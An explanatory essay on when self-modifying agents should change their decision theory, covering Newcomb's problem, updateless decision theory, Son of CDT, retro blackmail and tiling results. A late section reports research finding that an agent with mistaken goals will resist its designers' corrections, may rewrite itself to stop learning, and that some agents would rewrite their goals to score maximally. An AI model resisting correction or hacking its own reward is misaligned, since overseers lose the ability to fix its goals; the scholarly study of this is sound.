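# When a self-modifying agent should change its decision theory after a philosophical discovery

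## Decision theories, self-modification and the question of timing

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among an agent's options, given its beliefs and values. Philosophers usually compare these rules by checking which gives the right answer in a puzzle case. A further problem arises when an agent can replace its own rule. Such an agent may make a philosophical discovery, in the loose sense of learning something that bears on how it ought to choose. It might learn that the universe can hold far less of what it values than it had hoped, that a certain mathematical statement is true, that there is a kind of situation it had never imagined, or that its way of choosing rests on a mistake. When does such a discovery give the agent reason to change its decision theory, and why can the timing of the change affect its results?

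The puzzles come partly from academic philosophy and partly from LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI, where people wondered what a machine with access to its own source code would turn itself into. Nearly all of them derive from Newcomb's problem, a case about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who thought it up. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already predicted the agent's choice, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all this.

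| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under both of the main decision theories, the agent maximises expected value. For each option, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then takes the option with the largest sum. The theories differ over which probabilities to use.

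Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses probabilities conditional on the agent's having chosen the act. Suppose the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, whichever way the agent goes. Then one-boxing is strong evidence that the million is there:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent therefore takes one box. With these payoffs, it would do so with any predictor that is more than 50.05 percent accurate.

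Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act would bring about. The predictor has finished its work, and nothing the agent does now can alter what is in the box. Let *q* be the probability, in the agent's eyes, that the million is already there. Since the act has no effect on *q*, the same *q* goes into both sums:

- One-boxing: *q* × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: *q* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000 = *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

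Two-boxing wins by exactly $1,000 whatever *q* is, so a CDT agent takes both boxes.

Philosophers still disagree about which answer is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the main argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer, and causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. The entry also describes a way to reconcile the two camps, in which a defender of CDT can grant that a rational agent would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the prediction, but still hold that the act of one-boxing is irrational. This distinction may be only a fine point about the word "rational" for an agent that cannot rewrite itself, but an agent that can has to decide whether to install the disposition.

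### Policies and time 0

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Vladimir Nesov, 2009) describes a problem in which the agent, unlike in Newcomb's problem, knows what the predictor did before choosing. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor that can work out what the agent would do, says it has tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks for $100. Had it come up heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would hand over $100 on tails.

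Before the toss, the plan of paying on tails has an expected value of

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950,

while the plan of refusing is worth $0. After tails, paying is a plain loss of $100. The agent will never see the $10,000, and the probability of heads is now zero.

Nesov rules out the usual ways of avoiding a conflict between what looked best before the coin toss and what looks best after it. The agent hears of the game only after the coin has landed, so it could not have committed itself in advance, for instance by signing a contract that would cost it $1,000 if it refused to pay. Omega will never come back, so the agent gains nothing from a reputation for paying. The coin is also deterministic, so the agent can't justify paying by pointing to a large share of parallel worlds in which it collects.

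The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that CDT and EDT agents both refuse, although both would have seen the value of agreeing if Omega had asked in advance. They refuse because they first update their beliefs on what they have observed and then compare the acts still open to them.

The alternative is to choose a policy, a plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In Nesov's game, the two policies that matter are "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails". An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) chooses the policy that is best by a fixed set of earlier beliefs, then carries it out whatever it later observes. When it sees tails, it pays. It knows how the coin landed but does not use that knowledge to reconsider the policy.

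Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace UDT to a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai and give a neat argument for the policy-choosing part of it. An agent that chooses policies can always imitate an agent that updates, because "do whatever looks best given what you have seen" is itself a policy. The imitation does not work in the other direction. (Dai's proposal has a second part, on which the agent treats its choice as settling what its algorithm does wherever that algorithm runs, including inside a predictor's model of it.)

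EDT needs the same repair as CDT, though its one-boxing can make it look safer. Soares and Fallenstein describe a trading program that assigns a 0.4 percent probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the program perfectly, sends it a message asking for $100 million. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. An EDT agent that receives the message pays because paying is excellent evidence that there is no scandal, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. Before any message arrives, a program that would pay can expect to lose $100.2 million, while one that would refuse can expect to lose only $0.6 million.

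A UDT agent chooses its policy using its beliefs at a point called time 0, which need not be the date on which it became updateless. Suppose Omega tosses its coin on Thursday, the agent learns that evening that it landed tails, and on Friday the agent rewrites itself to follow UDT. If it sets time 0 at Friday, its starting beliefs already include tails, so it refuses to pay. If it sets time 0 at Wednesday, it pays. A comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* mentions the Friday version, in which the agent becomes updateless with respect to whatever beliefs it holds when making the change, as one option among several. That version is the natural default, but the idea of a policy doesn't require it.

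It matters little that on Wednesday the agent had never thought about Omega. If its Wednesday beliefs gave even a one-in-a-billion chance of meeting such a being, half of that chance lay with heads, and paying was still the better plan for that encounter. The answer could change if those beliefs included other possibilities. Commenters on Nesov's post invented a rival predictor, No-mega, that gives $10,000 to agents who *would have refused* Omega. Let *p* be the time-0 probability of meeting No-mega and 1 − *p* the probability of meeting Omega. Paying is then worth $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000 × *p*, so paying is the better policy only while *p* is below about 33 percent. One commenter replied that an agent who has actually met Omega can forget about No-mega. A UDT agent cannot dismiss No-mega that quickly, because No-mega pays according to the same policy, and the agent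 should evaluate that policy as of a time before it met either predictor. The better reply is that No-mega was always much less likely than Omega alone, which is a claim about the beliefs at time 0.

### Three changes that look alike

An agent self-modifies when it replaces its own decision rule or builds a successor that runs a different one. This is stronger than making a resolution. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes this kind of commitment as turning one's future self into an automaton that executes the plan without making its own decisions. He also considers it uncontroversial that an agent that can commit to one-boxing before the prediction should do so. Two-boxers can agree, because at that stage the commitment causes the predictor to fill the box.

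A decision theory is reflectively consistent if agents that follow it, and can rewrite their own decision rule, see no gain in doing so. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent that expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week has a good causal reason to stop being a CDT agent today. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski calls a theory that recommends switching to a different one "in some sense inconsistent". It is disputed whether recommending a switch shows a defect in the theory or only bad luck in its circumstances.

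It is easy to run together three things that might happen to an agent when it "changes its decision theory".

An agent may replace its decision theory because that theory recommends the replacement. The standard example is the CDT agent that rewrites itself before the predictor's visit. The agent has not changed its mind about CDT, and it judges its successor by what installing it will cause. That successor, known in the literature as Son of CDT, need not be a theory that anyone would defend on other grounds.

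An agent may also replace its theory because another one now seems correct. For example, a CDT agent might be persuaded by the argument about rich one-boxers after the predictor has left. According to CDT, switching would then be a mistake that costs the agent $1,000. Any reason it has to switch must come from the argument, not from CDT. An agent could therefore believe that its theory is wrong but never act on that belief because it still follows the theory.

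The agent may instead keep its theory and revise the beliefs from which the theory starts. Macé, Clifton and Kollin develop such a proposal for updateless agents in *Open-minded updatelessness*. When their agent becomes aware of a possibility that it left out when it chose its plan, it revises its time-0 beliefs to include that possibility and judges the plan afresh by the revised beliefs. In a reply on the paper's forum page, they explain that the agent follows the priors it thinks it should have set at the outset, had it been aware of everything it is aware of now. A UDT agent that had never thought of No-mega might stop paying Omega for this reason, if it then thought of No-mega and gave it a high enough probability. The agent would still be following UDT, but from better beliefs, though an onlooker could easily conclude that it had given up on the theory.

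### Four kinds of discovery

Discoveries differ in what they do to the calculation at time 0.

Learning how much value is attainable is most like seeing a coin land. An agent may start out thinking it equally likely that its universe can support a vast amount of what it cares about or only a little, and then learn that it can support only a little. The agent knew of both possibilities from the start and could have made a plan for each.

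Mathematical facts are harder to handle. Suppose that Omega consults a remote digit of pi instead of tossing a coin. The digit could never have been different, and a fast enough reasoner would have known it at time 0. The agent's uncertainty was logical, because the digit followed from what the agent already knew but the agent had not yet computed it. One can reasonably say that the agent should plan as if it still did not know the digit, but also ask why it should act on the odds it gave to an outcome that was impossible all along.

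An agent may also discover possibilities it had never conceived. De Canson's *The Nature of Awareness Growth* defines awareness growth as coming to entertain propositions of which one was previously unaware. This differs from learning whether a known possibility is true, because the agent has no earlier probability to revise. De Canson argues that standard Bayesian theory handles such cases well, though many philosophers believe it cannot do so without a dubious catch-all proposition, roughly "or something else". Awareness growth creates a practical problem for a UDT agent, which chose its plan by comparing policies over a list of possibilities that omitted the new one.

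Finally, an agent may discover something about the standards of rationality. The CDT agent persuaded by the argument about rich one-boxers changes its view of how it should use its probabilities, but the probabilities themselves can stay the same because it has learned nothing new about the boxes. Going back to its time-0 beliefs does not obviously help, since the agent would still have to decide which standard to judge the policies by.

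In all four cases, the timing of the change can matter as much as its content. With a perfect predictor, a CDT agent gains $999,000 by rewriting itself as a one-boxer the day before the prediction, but by its own calculation the same rewrite the day after costs it $1,000. A promise to pay Omega has an expected value of $4,950 before the coin toss and loses $100 after tails. An agent that binds itself early collects these gains, but it relies on its current beliefs and standards, some of which it may later reject. If it waits until it has thought the matter through, the coin may already have landed. This raises the question of whether an agent that makes a philosophical discovery should judge a change of decision theory by what it knows now, what it believed at some earlier time, or what it ought to have believed then.

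## What a causal decision theorist rewrites itself into

Suppose a CDT agent gets access to its own source code at 7 p.m. and can replace it with any program. It expects to meet Omega tomorrow, with the usual two boxes. Omega predicts what an agent will end up doing by scanning its code. The agent doesn't know when Omega scans, but it will find out before it has to choose, so it can write one instruction for an 8 p.m. scan and another for a 6 p.m. scan.

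An 8 p.m. scan will pick up whatever the agent writes at 7. If the agent writes "take one box", a perfect predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box, and the successor gets it. If the agent writes "take both boxes", the predictor leaves it empty and the successor gets $1,000. Writing the one-boxing instruction is therefore better by $999,000. If the predictor is imperfect, the agent does the same expected-value calculation as an EDT agent in the original problem, because its code is now a cause of the prediction.

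If the scan is at 6 p.m., the million is already either in the box or not when the agent starts typing. As before, *q* is the agent's probability that it is there.

| When Omega scans | Value if the successor takes one box | Value if it takes both | What the agent writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Take one |
| 6 p.m. | *q* × $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | Take both |

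The agent therefore adds an exception for early scans and counts it as a gain of $1,000. But Omega, reading the code at 6 p.m., could work out what the agent was going to write at 7. A perfect predictor would foresee the exception and leave the box empty, so the successor would get $1,000. An agent that was going to leave out the exception would have found $1,000,000. The CDT agent may understand all of this, and may even be sure that *q* is zero, but it still adds the exception because it treats *q* as fixed, and $1,000 is better than nothing.

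Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) describes the result as a "crippled and inelegant" version of the theory he was proposing, timeless decision theory (TDT). A TDT agent chooses as though it controlled the output of the computation it carries out, wherever else that computation runs. In the comments, one reader objected that an Omega who examined the code at 6:59 would know about the rewrite at 7:00, so the agent had no motive to write an exception for that Omega. The reply was that an agent persuaded by this argument would already be reasoning as TDT recommends, and would have taken one box without any rewriting. The objector eventually concluded that the two sides had understood self-modification differently. The objector had imagined the agent choosing a whole theory and letting it run, while the other side had imagined it dictating its successor's actions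 case by case.

### The rule and its fixed date

This successor is called Son of CDT. Arbital's *Son of CDT*, an entry on a site that explains mathematics and AI alignment, describes it as acting as if it controls only things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. A prediction is logically correlated with its actions, for example, when the predictor works it out from the successor's code. CDT ignores logical correlations, and UDT takes account of them however old they are, so Son of CDT falls between the two.

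Arbital adds that the moment when the CDT agent produced its successor's code has "magical significance" to the successor, and that all later descendants treat the same moment as special. Suppose the successor builds its own successor at 9 p.m. If it moved the special moment to 9, the new agent would take both boxes after an 8 p.m. scan, which the builder counts as a loss of $999,000. If it abolished the special moment, the new agent would take one box after a 6 p.m. scan, which the builder counts as a loss of $1,000. The successor therefore keeps the original moment, so the accidental timing of the first agent's rewrite affects how all its descendants choose.

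Soares and Fallenstein reach the same rule by asking what CDT recommends at different times. Their example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between an agent and its exact copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The agent has a chance to rewrite itself before somebody copies it, and each copy has another chance before the two play.

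Before it is copied, a CDT agent rewrites itself to cooperate, because both copies will inherit the change and it can expect 2 instead of 1. If it is copied before making this change, it regards the other player's move as independent of its own. If it gives probability *p* to the other's cooperating, cooperation is worth 2*p* and defection 2*p* + 1, so it does not rewrite itself. The copy reasons the same way, and each gets 1.

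The agent wants the same things on both occasions and can make the same rewrite. But CDT always works out the effects of acts from the present, and the present has changed. Soares and Fallenstein call this a drift in the agent's "optimization target", meaning its preferences together with its way of working out what would happen if it acted differently. Rewriting stops the drift by fixing the target as it stood at the time of the rewrite. The agent therefore has a good causal reason to repair this weakness in CDT if it notices it before the copying, but not if it notices it afterwards.

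### Why the clock is only a rough guide

How Son of CDT treats a prediction depends on whether the prediction was an effect of the rewrite. People often use the handy summary "updateless about everything after 7 p.m., causal about everything before", but it gives the wrong answer in some cases because it goes by time instead.

Suppose Omega scans the agent at 6 p.m., the agent rewrites itself at 7, and at 9 Omega predicts the successor's choice from the scan alone. The rewrite comes before the prediction but doesn't affect it, so the successor takes both boxes.

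Distance has the same effect. Suppose a predictor ten light-years away received a copy of the agent's code long ago and fills a box at 8 p.m. our time. A signal from the agent's rewrite would take at least ten years to reach it. If that box later reaches the agent, the successor will again take both boxes, even though by the clock the prediction came an hour too late to fall under the exception.

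The successor may treat two predictors differently even though they know the same things about it. Suppose both have a perfect 6 p.m. scan from which they can work out everything the agent will do for the rest of the week. One fills the box based on the scan. The other waits, watches what the successor does on Wednesday, and fills the box based on that. Both reach the same conclusions, but the rewrite affected only the predictor that watched, so the successor takes one box from that predictor and both boxes from the other.

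Going by the clock can give the wrong answer only for predictions made after 7, which may or may not depend on what the agent did at 7. Unless causes can work backwards, an earlier prediction can't depend on it, however good the predictor is. A comment under *Can you control the past* considers two people, Alice and Bob, who talk the problem over and settle on a new decision theory. They would still take both boxes if Omega had made its prediction before their conversation, even if Omega could have predicted the outcome of that conversation. The commenter concludes that a CDT agent has no real way to fix itself.

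Uncertainty makes the exception less important. Suppose the successor can't find out which scan Omega used, and let *r* be the probability that a perfect predictor read the new code. Otherwise it read the old code, and the contents of the box don't depend on the rewrite. Compared with two-boxing code, one-boxing code raises the chance of a full box by *r* but gives up a sure $1,000, so its expected gain is *r* × $1,000,000 − $1,000. This is positive whenever *r* is above 0.1 percent, so a CDT agent with even slight doubts about the age of the scan will write a successor that takes one box.

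### Retro blackmail

An agent can lose far more than a missed prize because of an old copy of its code. Soares and Fallenstein describe an honest researcher who can predict a wealthy trading program perfectly from its source code. The researcher has a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the program $150 million each. Once released, the virus does nothing for a day, and the program can stop it by sending the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only when confident that the program will pay.

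A CDT program pays once the virus is released, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. If it can rewrite itself before the researcher gets hold of its code, it can avoid both losses by making itself refuse to pay. The researcher reads the new code, sees that no money will come, and doesn't release the virus.

In the version that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher already has the program's *original* code. The program knows this, and it can still install a patch that would make it refuse before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher knows about that opportunity and allows for it. Let *d* be the program's probability that the researcher will release the virus. By CDT's reckoning, the program's expected losses are:

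- With the patch: *d* × $150 million
- Without the patch: *d* × $100 million

The same *d* appears in both lines because the researcher works from a copy of the original code, which patching the running program doesn't change. The patch therefore seems to cost *d* × $50 million, so the program declines it. The researcher foresees this, releases the virus and collects $100 million. If the original code had led the program to install the patch, the researcher would have foreseen that, and the program would have lost nothing.

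If the program is certain that the virus is coming, it should even be willing to spend $49 million to avoid the patch, since that plus the $100 million ransom is still less than $150 million. Soares and Fallenstein give this figure for the extreme case and note that the amount depends on how likely the program thinks the researcher's copy is to decline the patch.

Son of CDT pays as well, even though the researcher decides whether to attack only after the program has had the opportunity to rewrite itself. The timing doesn't protect the program because the researcher's decision depends on the old code. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an earlier rewrite would not help either. Even if the program could change itself before the researcher had any copy, the researcher would eventually obtain the *original* source code, perhaps from a backup, and the program cannot affect that once it is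 running.

Soares and Fallenstein observe that a version of CDT that chooses a whole policy in advance, as a UDT agent does, will refuse ordinary blackmail but still pay in the retro case. To refuse there too, it needs the second part of Dai's proposal, which treats the agent as also choosing what the researcher's model of it does.

A CDT program could acquire that way of thinking in a way CDT doesn't recommend, such as by reading a persuasive argument at 7 p.m. The conversion would protect the program only if the researcher could predict it from the original code, because the researcher would then expect a refusal and leave the program alone. If the conversion depended on a chance encounter that no study of the code could reveal, the researcher would have expected the program to pay, and refusing would only cost the converted program another $50 million.

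Other agents might also exploit a successor simply because of its ancestry. Suppose a CDT agent must propose a division of $10, and both sides get nothing if the other side rejects the proposal. An opponent that can credibly commit itself to reject anything below $9.99 will get $9.99, because the CDT agent prefers a cent to nothing. Some people expect such opponents to make the same demand of whatever a CDT agent builds, so that building a tougher successor brings no advantage. That seems doubtful to me as a general policy for the opponent

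It is hard to say which agents count as a CDT agent's offspring, because its acts may have influenced the birth of almost everyone who came after it. An opponent that punished all of them would be making the same demand of nearly every agent it met.

### Would a CDT agent accept a fully updateless successor?

Commenters on LessWrong have disagreed about whether a CDT agent would give its successor the exception for old predictions. One imagined a CDT agent that wants to make paperclips and can carry on without a successor, hand control to Son of CDT, or hand control to a fully updateless successor, which takes one box however old the scan is. The commenter expected the agent to choose the updateless successor because it would collect the million in more cases and could use the money to make more paperclips.

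Another commenter replied that a CDT agent would instead count the paperclips that handing over control would cause, with all the old predictions held fixed. The first commenter then admitted to assuming that switching on a successor would make Omega predict again, which may be true in some problems but isn't part of CDT.

The options look like this to a CDT agent when the predictor is perfect:

| Option | Value when the scan comes after the handover | Value when the scan came before it |
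|---|---|---|
| No successor | $1,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Son of CDT | $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Fully updateless successor | $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 |

Son of CDT is at least as good as the others in both columns, so the agent chooses it if it expects to meet even one predictor with an old scan. If Son of CDT isn't available, the agent can still choose a fully updateless successor. Compared with having no successor, this gains $999,000 whenever the scan is new and loses $1,000 whenever it is old, so the agent will choose it unless it expects more than 999 problems with old scans for every problem with a new one.

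Much of the disagreement is therefore about which programs the agent can write. The objector under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* was in effect offering it a choice between finished theories, and if the list is short enough, the updateless theory is the best choice by CDT's own standards. It could also be the best choice if the exception were troublesome to write and the agent expected to save only $1,000 by including it. An agent that can easily write any program will include the exception.

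Even then, the result should be called Son of CDT only if predictors reward agents for what they do or would do. Another commenter under Yudkowsky's post imagined an Omega that will examine the agent's code tomorrow and pay $1 million to anyone who doesn't subscribe to TDT. If the agent expected large rewards for picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, it would rewrite itself to do that.

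### How much the difference matters

Some people who favour updateless reasoning answer that the problem of old predictions hardly arises for human beings. It would require someone to have known our earlier selves well enough to predict which of two very similar rules we would later adopt, one with an exception for old predictions and one without, and almost nobody has had such a predictor.

How good the predictor must be depends on what it has to predict. A predictor much weaker than Omega might be unable to predict what picture an agent would draw on a blank sheet of paper, yet easily predict whether the agent will take one box. For the second task, it only has to reproduce the short calculation the agent uses to decide, not the rest of the agent's mind. The same calculation may run in many places and at many times. On this view, an agent's decision procedure can influence what follows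 any of these runs, including events in the agent's own past, but nothing before the earliest run.

An agent that settled on a decision theory long ago is easy to predict in Newcomb's problem. One that is still wavering is harder to predict, because its choice also depends on things like its temperament and the arguments it has just heard. Suppose a predictor knows exactly what CDT and its updateless rival would each do, but can't tell which the agent will adopt. The agent's choice between them is then no evidence about what that predictor put in the box, so the agent has no reason to become a one-boxer because of that predictor.

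With Newcomb's payoffs, an agent that takes old predictions into account does better to leave the exception out if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time about whether the agent will write it. An old friend might be that accurate. But the threshold is this low only because the prize is a thousand times the sure payment. If the opaque box held $2,000 instead of $1,000,000, the friend would have to be right more than 75 percent of the time, and the stakes in everyday dealings are usually closer to these. So the reply seems largely right for people. It is weaker for a program whose original code someone has archived, as in retro blackmail.

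It also leaves out cases that involve no predictor. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* counts a problem as Newcomblike if a decision can correlate with outside events that it doesn't physically cause, such as when you deal with an agent similar to you. If the universe is large enough, it may contain many similar reasoners who will never be in causal contact but would all do better if they all cooperated. A CDT agent won't cooperate with them, and neither will any of its descendants, because nothing that happens in those distant places is an effect of the rewrite. Anyone who thinks that most of the attainable value lies there will see this as an enormous loss. A causal theorist will answer that nothing was lost, because changing the program in one's own head changes no mathematical facts and does nothing for distant strangers. The size of the supposed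 loss therefore can't settle the argument between them.

People who come to favour one-boxing rarely do so on CDT's advice. A comment under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* remarks that there is no difference in principle between having once followed CDT and having been a child who didn't yet understand TDT. Both agents started with some other way of choosing. But an adult who has come to think that accurate predictions matter has no motive to make an exception for those made in childhood, whereas an agent that changed its rule on CDT's advice does have a motive to ignore predictions made before the change. Two agents could thus rewrite themselves on the same evening and behave alike in every later problem, yet choose differently when a perfect predictor had filled the box that afternoon. The one that changed its mind would find $1,000,000 in it, and the one following CDT's advice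 would leave with $1,000.

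## Reflective consistency as a reason to change

Many people on LessWrong object to CDT because a CDT agent can have good causal reasons to rewrite itself. They argue that a theory can't be the right account of how to choose if it recommends that its followers stop following it. If they are right, an agent could learn that its theory is mistaken just by using it to decide how to modify itself.

### Keeping to a plan and keeping a rule

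An agent that follows a reflectively consistent decision theory never expects to gain by switching to another. It may still tidy its code or make it faster, because it would follow the same theory afterwards.

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes to act, it still prefers the act it had planned for that situation. Plans can include conditions, so someone who plans to take an umbrella only if it is raining doesn't break the plan by looking out of the window first.

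An agent can fail this test without meeting any predictors. The wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* gives the example of hyperbolic discounting, a way of valuing delayed rewards in which a short delay matters more the sooner it starts. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by one plus the number of days it must wait. Today it prefers $110 in 31 days (110/32, or about 3.44) to $100 in 30 days (100/31, or about 3.23). Thirty days later, it prefers $100 immediately to $110 the next day, which it now values at only 55. If it could rewrite itself today, it would install a rule that makes it wait the extra day. An agent that discounts by a fixed percentage per day never reverses its preference, so it has no use for such a rule.

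The hyperbolic discounter wants to rewrite itself because it foresees that it will abandon its plan. But an agent that has never broken a plan could also have a reason to switch theories, for example if Omega offered $1 million to any agent that switched. An agent can also keep its plans, see no reason to switch, and still do badly. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. A CDT agent never expects to gain by rewriting itself, so it takes both boxes as planned and leaves with $1,000.

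In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni disputes that an agent ought to carry out its earlier plans. He appeals to time-slice rationality, the view that an agent is not a single decision-maker across time. On this view, an agent that refuses to pay Omega after tails hasn't failed itself, because the agent that wanted to pay was in effect somebody else. This doesn't remove the reason to self-modify, though. People often have good reasons to bind others with contracts, and Wednesday's agent may have equally good reasons to bind Friday's.

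### Why an updateless agent leaves itself alone

Suppose a UDT agent has set time 0 before Omega's coin toss and considers installing a rule to pay on tails. It would gain nothing, because its policy is already to pay. Paying is worth $4,950 by its time-0 beliefs, whether or not it rewrites itself first. After tails, it could save $100 by installing a rule to refuse. But rewriting itself to refuse on tails is also a policy, and Omega would have foreseen it, so it is worth $0 by the time-0 beliefs.

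Demski proves a general version of this by treating an agent as a series of agent-moments, each of which makes a single decision. An earlier moment *trusts* a later one if, given a certain list of possible modifications to the later moment, it wouldn't prefer to make any of them. A property *tiles* if earlier moments trust later ones even when the list includes changes that would remove the property. The two moments needn't belong to the same agent, so the definition of trust also covers a person deciding whether to leave an AI system's decisions alone.

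If the world responds only to behaviour, an ideal UDT agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For every policy that includes self-modification, there is a policy without it that looks the same from outside. For example, where a self-modifying robot alters its circuits with a soldering iron, the other robot only pretends to, and later chooses to do what the new circuits would have made it do. The two policies are worth the same, so the agent may be indifferent between them, but no self-modifying policy can beat every policy without self-modification.

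This argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent always judges policies by the same time-0 beliefs and the same values.
- It can compare whole policies, covering every observation it might make, and will carry out the best one.
- A rewrite does exactly what the agent intends and can't change what the agent did earlier.
- The world rewards or punishes the agent only for what it does or would do.

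Demski calls the last of these a fairness assumption. Punishing agents for walking east would be fair, because any agent can walk in another direction, but punishing them for being written in C++ instead of Python would be unfair. If Omega gave $1 million to every agent written in C++, a UDT agent written in Python would have an excellent reason to rewrite itself in C++.

Philosophical discoveries tend to violate the first two assumptions, for example when an agent thinks of a possibility that its time-0 beliefs left out.

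### Trust without foresight

An agent that makes all its decisions in one initial calculation never has to trust its later self, because it has already made that self's decisions. Real agents have to work out much of what to do as they go. Demski therefore wants results that respect the "Vingean principle", which requires an agent to be able to trust its later self without predicting exactly what that self will do.

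Earlier work on tiling studied agents that had to *prove* that their successors' acts would be good. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, makes this difficult. It implies that a consistent system of the usual kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that relies on such a system has trouble proving that a successor relying on the same system will act well. Demski avoids this obstacle by using agents that reason with probabilities.

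The version of UDT that compares whole policies is called UDT 1.1. Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, also uses time-0 beliefs, but it chooses one response at a time and remains uncertain about the others. This can give it a motive to self-modify. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then forgets which one it pressed and has to press again, knowing that it is the second time. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice and nothing otherwise. Let *p* be its probability that the other press is green. Then:

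- Pressing green is worth *p* × $10
- Pressing red is worth (1 − *p*) × $5

Red looks better whenever *p* is below one third. If the agent puts *p* at 20 percent both times, it will press red twice and get $5. If it rewrote itself to press green the second time, it could press green now and be sure of $10.

Demski's first theorem about UDT 1.0 assumes that such traps don't occur. It requires that whenever a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual policy, each act in it also looks at least as good to the agent as the act it would actually choose. Given this assumption and fairness, the agent never strictly prefers to self-modify. Demski finds the result unsatisfying because the agent's trust in itself rests on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good.

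A further theorem improves on this because the agent must know that its later self will follow UDT 1.0 but needn't know which act that self will choose. The proof still needs a strong assumption about how well the agent can judge its later choices, namely that it values "whatever my later self finds best" at least as highly as if it had found the best act itself. Demski compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. The proof also assumes that the agent's best choices on different occasions fit together, and that forcing a response is worth exactly as much as already being disposed to give it.

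Most importantly here, each rewrite in this theorem can change only one response and can't force further rewrites. Adopting a new decision theory could change many responses, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Demski expects that this limit can be relaxed a good deal, but that some limit will remain for agents that learn from experience. They can't learn whether a permanent change was good, because they will never have seen all its consequences.

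### When rewriting does no harm

An agent might also use self-modification to change its goals. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, model an agent that at every step chooses an act in the world and the policy or goals of its next version. The agent's goals give each step a score between 0 and 1, and later steps count for less. The agent's choices depend on how it estimates its total score.

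One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and wants to win. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to replace its goals with new ones that give a score of 1 whatever happens.

| Type of agent | How it judges the future | What it does about the command |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goals it will have then | Types it, to be satisfied with everything |
| Ignorant | By its present goals, assuming that rewriting won't affect its later moves | May or may not type it, since it sees no difference |
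| Realistic | By its present goals, allowing for how a rewrite would affect its later moves | Doesn't type it, because it would stop trying to win |

If each step counts for 90 percent as much as the one before, the highest possible total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The hedonistic agent gets this total just by typing the command. The realistic agent would give the same future a low score, because it foresees many lost games and still cares about winning.

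Everitt and colleagues prove that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only harmless changes to itself. Whatever it becomes will still choose acts that are optimal by its original goals. This strengthens a result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) about an agent that rewrites itself only for a definite gain. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent stays safe even if it sometimes rewrites itself with nothing to gain.

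The theorem does not apply to the CDT agent, which also judges its successor by its present goals but has good reason to become a one-boxer. Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes depends only on its acts in the world, never on its rewrites, and Newcomb's predictor breaks this assumption by reading the code. The theorem also covers only situations the agent actually reaches, so later versions may respond terribly in all the others. That is harmless in a world without predictors, but Omega pays people for what they would have done in situations that never arose.

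A realistic agent may also protect its mistakes. Everitt and colleagues note that if its designers gave it the wrong goals, it will resist their attempts to correct those goals. If its goals change as it learns, it will want to modify itself to stop learning. Such an agent could rewrite itself to prevent a discovery about value from changing its goals, and it would be right to do so by its present standards.

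### From what an agent would become to what it should be

The argument from reflective consistency is that if agents of type X would turn themselves into agents of type Y, we should build type Y in the first place, and an agent of type X should switch to type Y immediately.

The argument from reflective consistency is most convincing as advice to a builder. Building a program that will replace its own decision rule at the first opportunity is a roundabout way to get the replacement, and the wiki's entry warns that self-modification is risky. But the builder needs to check what the replacement would be, because CDT agents turn themselves into Son of CDT. The argument therefore doesn't show that anybody should build a UDT agent. Son of CDT is also reflectively consistent, since none of its descendants expects to gain by moving the original cut-off. Passing the test of reflective consistency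 shows that an agent with a given rule will keep it, but several rival rules can pass.

Whether reflective consistency gives an existing agent a reason to change depends on timing. A CDT agent has no reason to change its decision theory to influence a predictor that has already scanned it.

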